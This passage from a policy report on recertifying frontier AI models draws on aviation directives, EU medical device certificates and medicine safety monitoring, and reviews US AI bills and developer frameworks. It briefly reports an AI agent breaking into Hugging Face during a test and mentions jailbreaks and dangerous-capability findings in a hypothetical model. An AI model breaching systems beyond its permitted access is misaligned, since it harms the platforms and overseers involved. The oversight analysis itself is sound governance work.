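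The bill is inconsistent about what the verifier judges. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework and practices, so the verifier is judging a company. Yet the verifier can lose its licence if models it has "verified" turn out to be inadequately protected. It can also lose its licence if advances in technology make its methods obsolete, which is sensible because a fixed testing budget quickly goes out of date.

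Trahan has since proposed changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she released a section-by-section summary on 19 November but had still not released the bill's text a week later.

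The original bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on audits and incident reporting, so the dispute also affects who can shorten a review interval that proves too long. Industry representatives want one national standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a three-year bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law when the panel met on 1 December.

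Another federal proposal, the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency examine a model before its first release and again before the developer deploys it with substantial modifications. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review period would be 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill would require a substantive review of the model itself, but after release only a substantial modification would trigger one, so it would miss Heron's July, October and December events. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary government access before release.

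The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days. A covered incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. In the breach that preceded the bill, an agent built on OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Such an event could still give a certifier important evidence about a related model already in use.

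Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. The charter would license the company rather than its individual models, which can be withdrawn long before a ten-year renewal. Three of the four models in Facchini's first audit disappeared within a year from the services that had offered them.

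The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also concerns companies. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

### The developers' own schedules

SB 53 requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review their frameworks at least once a year. They have more freedom over when to reassess a particular model, and they have used different methods.

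Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, provides for Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover the company's models and safeguards together, so a new report can account for a jailbreak or a better test even if no model has changed. The schedule is roughly the same as the EU code's, but without the exemption for unchanged models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) relies more on triggers. It calls for a new review when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model means that the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same three. This similarity helps explain the gap in the bill, since a definition based on deployment decisions barely covers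 an attacker's progress or a researcher's discovery.

Under its first schedule, in the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Such tests can catch a dangerous capability as it develops. But once training ends, neither threshold triggers another test of the finished model, however long customers use it.

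## How does aviation keep aircraft certified without an expiry date?

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft design once, normally with no expiry date. They rely instead on a duty to report defects and on repair orders that can bind every operator of a design within a day or two. This arrangement failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and worked quickly on the Airbus A320 in 2025. Both problems involved flight-control software, which makes the cases especially relevant to AI models.

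### The design and the individual aircraft

A type certificate covers a design. In the United States it stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, according to the rule reprinted in training material from ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses. UK CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity* also gives British type certificates unlimited duration, provided the holder keeps complying with the certification rules.

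Each aircraft built to the design needs its own certificate, because aircraft wear out and airlines repair and modify them. An American certificate normally lasts as long as the aircraft stays on the US register, according to *§ 21.181 Duration* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. European rules also require a current airworthiness review certificate, which lasts one year. To issue it, a reviewer goes through the aircraft's records and inspects the aircraft, checking among other things that the operator has made every mandatory repair. An approved organisation that has managed the aircraft continuously can extend the certificate twice, by a year each time, so a full review may come only every third year.

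American law does put an expiry date on one kind of design approval, the provisional type certificate. The FAA can issue one before a manufacturer has finished proving a design, for limited purposes such as crew training and demonstration flights. According to eCFR's *§ 21.77 Duration*, it lasts 24 months or 12, depending on its class. A frontier model is arguably closer to a provisionally certified design than to a finished airliner, since testers keep finding new capabilities in weights that haven't changed.

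The weights resemble a type design. Copies of a file don't wear out, so inspecting one is as informative as inspecting a thousand. But a bank's private version, with its own tools and looser filters, is more like an aircraft that an airline has modified. A yearly check in the European style could establish whether such a version still matches an approved configuration and whether its operator has applied every fix. A computer could do much of this daily by comparing fingerprints and settings. People have to judge whether the design itself is still acceptable, and in aviation they do so when an event prompts a review rather than on a schedule.

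### From a defect to a repair order

The process usually starts with the manufacturer. Under a federal rule, 14 CFR 21.3, it must report any failure or defect that it determines has led to one of a list of occurrences, including fires and malfunctions that interfere with the flight controls, according to ARSA (2023). It must report within 24 hours of determining that the failure occurred. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* puts collecting, monitoring and investigating events before the decision on whether to report them, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. The "reasonable grounds" test in the EU's code for general-purpose models has a similar weakness.

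Manufacturers don't have to report failures that they determine resulted from improper maintenance or use (ARSA, 2023). Copying this exception into a rule for AI would be a serious mistake. Every jailbreak is improper use, so developers could choose not to report any of them.

The FAA then decides whether the problem calls for an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order covering a type of aircraft, engine or part. An FAA engineer opens the case by preparing a worksheet, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues a directive when an unsafe condition both exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A flaw in a model's weights would automatically meet the second requirement, because every copy has the same flaw.

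To judge how urgent the problem is, the FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In simplified form, it estimates the accidents to expect if nobody fixes the fault:

expected accidents = hours the fleet has left to fly × faults per hour × chance that a fault causes an accident

Suppose 1,000 aircraft will each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. If a fault occurs once in 10 million hours, it will occur about nine times. If a third of those faults end in an accident, the estimate is three accidents. If pilots instead recover 99 times out of 100, the estimate falls to 0.09. The flight hours and fault rate come from flight schedules and maintenance records, but the share of faults that end in an accident may be little more than a guess about how people behave in an emergency. The FAA makes a similar calculation for the period before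 airlines complete a fix, which helps it set the deadline for that fix.

A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how crews fly the aircraft. An operator that ignores it commits a new violation with every flight. Operators can propose a different repair or a later deadline, but an FAA manager must approve it before they use it. They must also keep records of which directives apply to each aircraft and how they complied, so inspectors can check.

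The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes comments before adopting it. When the danger is too urgent for that, the agency can send an emergency directive straight to known owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend the 737's type certificate, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The amended design, the MAX, had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more authority. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that the FAA group in Seattle responsible for judging pilot training didn't learn of this redesign until after the first MAX crash. Part of the assessment was therefore out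 of date before the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

Boeing had also underestimated the risks of MCAS. According to the Inspector General's findings, relayed in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, Boeing's safety analysis did not rate the system-level risks as catastrophic, so the company let MCAS depend on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, that sensor fed wrong data to MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software activated more than 20 times, the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

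The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days later. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moves. FlyerTalk reports that the directive did not mention MCAS. The directive also left the software unchanged, so if MCAS malfunctioned, safety depended on pilots who might never have heard of it.

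Boeing had spent years making sure that pilots moving to the MAX would need no time in a simulator. After the MAX was certified, the company discouraged foreign airlines from setting their own simulator requirements, according to the House Transportation Committee. In June 2017, 16 months before the Lion Air crash, a Boeing pilot complained in a message that the airline might want simulator training. The customer's doubts could have prompted a review of the training decision, but Boeing treated them as a sales problem.

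In a TARAM assessment completed in December 2018, the FAA projected about 15 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software as it was. The agency still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, because it believed the November instructions would control the risk in the meantime. A House committee made the projection public a year later.

Fifteen accidents over a fleet life of 30 to 45 years is one every two or three years, which may have made a wait of a few months look tolerable. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about three months after the assessment, killing 157 people. Only a few hundred MAXs were flying by then, a small part of the fleet that Boeing expected to build, so the projection implied that the risk in those early months was much lower than the average over the fleet's life. One crash can't prove the estimate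 wrong, but this one suggests that the FAA had overestimated pilots' ability to recover.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and others had already done so. Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft soon after the second crash, but senior officials overruled them. The FAA had reasons to wait. According to the Inspector General's 2023 review of the delay, quoted by Phelps in *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the first raw data lacked the detail needed for a comparison with Lion Air, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be involved. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators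 had acted before having data linking the accidents.

The foreign regulators had the better argument. Two new aircraft of the same design had crashed within five months, and the FAA had already projected more crashes. It was reasonable to demand proof that the accidents were unrelated before letting the planes carry passengers again.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max lasted 20 months. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA lifted it in November 2020, after Boeing had updated MCAS and made other changes. The FAA never revoked the type certificate but prohibited flights, a power that Heron's certifier lacked.

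The trigger had worked, since the first crash started a review within days and the review found a serious hazard. The FAA's mistake was in how it responded. The Inspector General found in 2023 that the agency still lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, which the temporary fix had depended on, and that it hadn't updated the underlying guidance for more than a decade. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that TARAM produces very precise numbers from subjective judgements, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. FLYING adds that all the national guidance on the method was in a single handbook. The Inspector General's recommendations included documenting how the FAA makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday.

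An expiry date might have helped with the MAX, depending on when it fell. The House Transportation Committee (2020) dates the aircraft's type certificate data sheet to 8 March 2017. A one-year certificate would have come up for renewal seven months before the first crash, when no accident had yet drawn attention to MCAS. A two-year certificate would have lapsed on 8 March 2019, two days before the second crash. The FAA might well have renewed it, since it had already decided in December 2018 to keep the aircraft flying. But someone at the FAA would have had to sign a new approval with a projection of 15 fatal accidents on file, which is harder than leaving an existing approval in place.

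A hazard can remain for years after a less dramatic event. In 2026, the Inspector General found that the FAA had followed its policy after two smoke incidents on MAX aircraft in 2023, but that pilots were still vulnerable to the same problem, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The FAA accepted the Inspector General's recommendations but defended its review process.

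### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident records, describes how US investigators collected the flight recorders and sent the elevator and aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll, to their manufacturer in France for examination.

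On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and instructed airlines to act immediately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the instructions compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, required airlines to replace version L104 of the computer with version L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight. An aircraft could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

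This was a rollback. EASA attributes the vulnerability to a software update. CTV News' *Europe’s Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* cites industry sources as saying that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft would only need to go back to earlier software. Older aircraft took longer because engineers had to swap the computer to change its software. EASA also barred airlines from putting L104 back on a repaired aircraft or installing it in the same configuration on another. Without such a ban, an ordinary update could reinstall a withdrawn version.

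About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, were potentially affected. By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed work, according to Airbus. The speed depended on knowing which aircraft had which version. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 had a configuration that might need the fix, at three hours of labour each. However, The Star's *Airbus issues major A320 recall, threatening global flight disruption* (2025) reports that a Finnair flight left almost an hour late because its pilots had to find out which software version their aircraft had.

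The regulators acted without a full explanation. Airbus's early analysis had identified the computer only as a possible contributing factor. Two days after the order, Ladkin (2025) noted in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion among safety engineers, that it was still unclear how a software change alone could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. EASA issued the order without its usual full consultation, which it held the following April. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order, keeping the original requirement, listing the affected computers by part number and permitting other suitable replacements.

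The A320 order took 29 days from the incident, compared with nine for the first MAX directive, but it was a much better response because it removed the suspect software instead of leaving pilots to cope with it. It was also easier to issue, since Airbus had an earlier version that airlines had already flown and the safe option meant a few days of cancelled flights. MCAS was new with the MAX, and removing it would have changed how the certified aircraft handled. A regulator is more likely to act on limited evidence when it can order something less drastic than a grounding, which is a good reason for AI developers to keep their previous versions ready to run.

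### From aircraft to models

For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a rollback could be faster than any fix in aviation, because the developer controls every copy and can change them all without sending an engineer anywhere. But a rollback fixes only problems that an update introduced. Heron's developer could undo the March fine-tuning, the looser classifier in May and the code terminal in August. After a rollback, the forum would still know about July's jailbreak, and December's mail-order laboratory would still be open. October's weapons finding concerned something the January model could already do, so the developer would have to restrict access or build better safeguards.

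Published weights are much harder to deal with. Anyone can download them, copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody has a list of who did. An aviation-style directive binds whoever operates the product, so a government could in principle make it illegal to keep running a dangerous version, but it would not know where to send the order. For open weights, regulators therefore have to rely almost entirely on the assessment before release, because there may be no effective way to fix problems afterwards.

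TARAM also needs limits on how often the worst failures may occur. Aviation has these, along with lists of failures that manufacturers must report. Nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for frontier models, although Buhl and colleagues' sketch shows what one could look like. Even with an agreed limit, a failure rate per request would be a poor guide to harm from misuse. Solar radiation corrupts data at random, but an attacker who fails a thousand times can post the one prompt that worked, and everyone else can then succeed at the first attempt. Fleet risk assessment fits better where nobody is trying to cause the failure, such as when an assistant deletes the wrong files, because the operator can count the tasks and the errors.

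Attackers also complicate publication. The FAA publishes its directives in full, and readers can't use them to increase the solar radiation that prompted the A320 order. But a public notice describing a jailbreak before developers have blocked it would teach people how to use it. A regulator issuing similar directives for AI models would need to send the details to developers and operators first and publish them later. The FAA's emergency procedure is a partial precedent, since the agency sent the A320 order directly to owners in November and published it in the Federal Register in January.

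The largest gap between aviation and AI is in finding out what happened. The JetBlue flight left 22 people injured, so something had clearly gone wrong, and investigators from outside the airline and the manufacturer had the recorders and the computers. If a model helps somebody plan an attack, there may be no sign of it until much later, if ever. Only the developer holds the conversation records, and nobody does if the person ran a private copy. AI appears to have no standing body with the powers of an air accident investigator, so a certifier waiting for an event to trigger a review would depend heavily on what developers chose to look for and report.

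## What have medical devices shown about expiring certificates?

Europe puts an expiry date on certificates for medical devices, and the United States does not. Both use audits or inspections, incident reports and recalls, so comparing them gives some idea of what a fixed date adds. The date makes manufacturers update their evidence even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. But it also created a deadline that assessors could not meet, and it did not expose a French company that spent years filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

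### The two regimes

In the EU, a medium- or high-risk device needs a certificate from a notified body, the same type of assessor that the AI Act uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, limits each certificate to five years. A manufacturer can apply for extensions of up to five years each, but the notified body must reassess the device every time.

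In the US, the riskiest devices generally need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This approval has no routine expiry date. The FDA can order further studies, inspect factories, order recalls and, after offering the manufacturer a hearing, withdraw the approval.

The EU classes in the table run from IIa (low to medium risk) through IIb to III (high risk).

| | EU certificate | US premarket approval |
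|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Five years at most | None |
| Routine audits or inspections | At least every 12 months | Schedule based on risk |
| Unannounced audits | At least every five years | No fixed interval |
| Manufacturer's safety report | At least yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa | Normally yearly |
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

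The European incident deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the incident, and a manufacturer that isn't sure whether it has to report must report anyway. This is stricter than the American aviation rule, under which a slow investigation postpones the deadline. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the notified body must also decide after each report whether to audit the manufacturer unannounced.

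To renew a certificate, the manufacturer must submit a summary of every change to the device, including any it hasn't yet reported, and of what it has learned since the last certification. The summary must also cover new scientific findings, changes in test methods and experience with comparable devices. A similar list for AI models would cover all six of Heron's events.

The best argument for an expiry date is that it forces a review even when the product has not significantly changed. COCIR's *Re-certification under the MDR and IVDR* (2025), an industry guide, confirms that the manufacturer must still submit a renewal file in that case. It adds that the review concentrates on changes and experience in use instead of repeating the whole assessment. The EU's code for general-purpose models, by contrast, lets developers skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed.

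### The queue at the notified bodies

The Medical Device Regulation replaced less demanding directives on 26 May 2021. Devices already on sale needed new certificates under the regulation, and few notified bodies had permission to issue them. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to European Commission figures published in January 2023. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

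In 2023 the EU extended the transition deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class and on certain conditions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies under the regulation and acknowledges that the extensions reduced the risk of shortages only in the short term.

Most of this queue came from a one-off change in the rules rather than from routine renewal. But because certificates expired, the shortage of assessors threatened hospitals' supplies. Regulators who must choose between extending certificates and risking shortages of devices will usually extend them, and patients then rely on older evidence than the original expiry date would have allowed. Assessors may be overstretched again in 2027 and 2028, when five-year certificates issued in 2022 and 2023 will need renewal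 just as the extended transition ends.

There are far fewer frontier models than medical devices, so a certification scheme for them would have a shorter queue. But few people can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, and a short validity period would require their time more often. A regulator should probably check how many assessors are available before it sets the period.

### The proposal to drop the five-year limit

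In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the general time limit on certificates. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* reports that they would remain valid indefinitely unless a notified body had justified reasons to limit their validity, such as pending clinical data. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* adds that notified bodies would still carry out audits and periodic reviews based on risk.

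In its evaluation, the Commission found that the regulation had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but at costs that were often disproportionate to these benefits. It warns that manufacturers, especially small ones, may stop supplying devices, which would also harm patients. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025) reports that manufacturers had made ending the five-year limit one of their main demands.

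There is a reasonable case for this. A notified body that already visits every year shouldn't need a deadline to look at new evidence, and under a fixed interval it puts as much effort into reviewing a proven device as a doubtful one.

The main argument against the change is that doubtful devices would tend to stay on the market, much as the 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash. At present, a certificate lapses unless the manufacturer makes a case for extending it. Under the proposal, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, it would remain valid unless somebody made a reasoned decision to limit, suspend or withdraw it.

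"Periodic" is also vague. Baker McKenzie points out that someone still has to decide how often the reviews would happen. Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, has proposed amendments that would write "risk-adaptive surveillance" into the regulation and turn recertification into a periodic review if the validity rules change.

The overhaul was still described as conditional on 30 June 2026. In March, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) had given summer as the expected time of adoption. The latest consolidated version of the regulation is dated 19 July. Two much narrower measures, which widen exemptions for certain devices, took effect that day, according to Abreu Advogados' *New European Commission Delegated Regulations on Medical Devices* (2026). The five-year limit therefore appears to be still in force.

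Of the proposal's provisions, the exception for pending data suits frontier models best. The evidence about a new frontier model is always pending, unlike the evidence about a hip implant whose ten years of good results justify a longer certificate.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose breast implants went to an estimated 300,000 or more women worldwide. For about a decade, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design.

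TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design file. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had any implants tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV.

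Under the directive then in force, PIP's certificates expired after at most five years, so the fraud must have gone undetected through at least one renewal. The renewals missed it because the auditors checked documents, which described the gel PIP was supposed to use.

An event-triggered inspection exposed the fraud. Surgeons had reported a growing number of ruptured implants, and in March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the industrial silicone and halted sales. But the inspection depended on implants having already ruptured in patients, and nobody had tested for the problem at the factory before then.

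A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts reached different conclusions about the certifier, TÜV. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations once they had evidence that a device might not comply. It left liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim against TÜV later that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

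The EU tightened the audits after the scandal. A 2013 recommendation called for an unannounced audit at least every three years, according to DQS's *CE marking notes on handling unannounced audits*, but the later regulation requires one at least every five. During these visits, the notified body must now test a sample of products or take samples from the production process. It can also take devices from the market. For class III devices, which include breast implants, the European Parliament and Council also added a check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material bought or produced match the number of finished devices. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with its sales of implants might have ended the fraud years earlier.

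For an AI model, a certifier could do the equivalent of taking a device from the market to test it by opening an ordinary customer account. It could then send the same prompts to the public product and to the version the developer supplied for testing. These can differ without any fraud, as the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints showed. Without this check, a renewal audit could examine a different model from the one customers use.

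### When AI-enabled devices fail

AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, are much narrower than frontier models, but data on their recalls exist. Most reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a manufacturer using this route must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but need not show that it improves patients' health. Like premarket approval, clearance has no routine expiry date.

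In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the 182 events.

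A few devices with many recalls could distort the 43% figure, so the share of devices with no recalls is more informative. Lee and colleagues estimate it at 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in year one, another 3.1% in the next two years, and only 1.7% in the two years after that. Most first recalls would therefore happen well before a five-year certificate came up for renewal.

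*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) later found a similar pattern. Of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Half of those recalls would have come after a 15-month renewal audit.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the study, called in Optometry Times (2025) for "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" or else proper human studies beforehand. The proposal rests partly on the study's finding that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Fraser and Caiani provide weaker support. They estimate that missing information about clinical studies raised the rate of recall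 by 39%, but their interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase, so there may be no effect.

Both studies support reviewing devices again within the first year or two. They don't show that an expiry date would have prevented harm, because every problem that led to a recall in the data was found without one. A renewal audit would have helped only where it found the fault sooner. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and such fixes may be common for AI products.

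### The failures nobody reports

Recalls depend on somebody noticing a problem, and American reporting of problems is weak. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-enabled devices to only 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of those reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these are not necessarily the worst products, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

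The reports are often nearly useless. None includes the location of the event, and almost a third lack its date. Two describe deaths, but in both cases nothing in the text suggests that the device was responsible. Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's categories, which it developed for hardware, don't fit the ways AI fails. If a diagnostic tool slowly becomes less accurate because the patient population has changed, it hasn't malfunctioned on any particular day, so a doctor may see nothing to report.

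Doctors and patients submit few of the adverse event reports on medical devices. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* says that about 0.5% of American reports come from healthcare facilities and about 0.7% from voluntary reporters. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes low reporting to people not connecting the harm with the device, not knowing how to report it, or working where reporting isn't customary. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* notes that nobody can calculate failure rates from the FDA's database, because it doesn't record how many devices are in use.

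Frontier developers can count every request to the models they host, but they are less able to see harm than a hospital, which knows when its patient gets worse. A scheme for frontier models that relied on incident reports alone would therefore probably miss more harm than the FDA does.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators also have to deal with manufacturers who want to improve a device after approval. In the EU, a notified body must approve any change to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. This process is workable for a pacemaker but slow for software that its maker retrains every few months.

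In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to accept predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application. The plan describes each intended change, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

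Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images and does no worse for any age group. The company could not use the plan to release a version that found only 93%. Teaching the software to find tumours would need a separate application, because that is a new use.

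The intended-use limit does most of the work here, and it would do very little for a chatbot, whose intended use is almost anything. A plan for a frontier model would have to set its limits in terms of capabilities and safeguards. Some updates could meet that condition:

| Update to a frontier model | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Tightening a classifier to block a new jailbreak | Yes, if the new version blocks the attack and still stops the old ones |
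| Loosening a classifier to reduce needless refusals | Yes, within a stated minimum for harmful requests blocked |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow subject | Perhaps, with repeated tests for dangerous capabilities and a count of changed answers outside the subject |
| Adding a code terminal or memory | Rarely, since the new abilities are what an assessor needs to discover |
| Replacing the model with a successor | No |

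Fine-tuning is the doubtful case because average scores can hide large changes, as *Where Did the Update Go?* found with medical training. The certifier should also keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise tune each update to pass. It should run at least some of the tests itself, since after PIP it would be unwise to rely entirely on a company's own paperwork.

A plan of this kind would have let Heron's developer make its May change without a new review, but only if the looser classifier still met the minimum. It would not have prevented the July jailbreak, but it could have shortened how long the jailbreak worked, because the developer could have released a tighter classifier as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

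## How are medicines reviewed and withdrawn after approval?

Medicines are a good comparison for a model whose weights never change. A tablet sold ten years after approval normally has the same active ingredient as the ones in the trials, so if a regulator withdraws it on safety grounds, people have usually learned something new about it. Medicines regulators have elaborate systems for collecting this kind of knowledge, and they do find harms, though often years after the first report. The EU has now decided that it can do this mostly without expiry dates on approvals.

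### What approval trials miss

Companies typically test a new medicine on a few thousand people before approval. Suppose the medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case, and a single case could easily look like a coincidence. If a million people then take the medicine, about 100 will suffer liver failure.

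Trials also miss harms that appear only after the trial ends. They often exclude frail patients and people with several illnesses, who may take the medicine once it is approved. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that the faster American approval routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and cites studies linking faster approval to more safety problems afterwards.

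Pre-release testing of a frontier model has the same weakness.

### From a report to a decision

After approval, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a medicine has harmed someone. For example, a doctor might report that a patient had liver failure two weeks after starting a new antibiotic. The report goes into a database alongside any similar reports. If a reviewer or a computer finds a pattern, the regulator has a "signal". *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors* gives the World Health Organization's definition of a signal as information about a possible causal link between a medicine and a harmful event, which suggests a need for further evaluation.

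A reviewer then validates the signal, checking whether it warrants a full investigation. The reviewer removes duplicate reports, confirms that the liver trouble began after the treatment did, looks for other causes such as alcohol, and checks whether the label already lists it. If the signal passes these checks, the regulator assesses it against trial data, published research and health records. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) leads this work and recommends what to do.

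The action can be as mild as a new warning on the label or a letter to doctors. A regulator can also bar the medicine for certain patients, suspend its sale while further studies continue, or withdraw it.

With far too many reports for anyone to notice every pattern by eye, regulators use statistics to decide where to look. One of the most common measures is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, which the UK regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It compares how often a reaction features in reports about one medicine with how often it features in reports about all the others:

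PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The letters stand for the four groups of reports in this table, which uses invented numbers.

| | Reports naming the reaction | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

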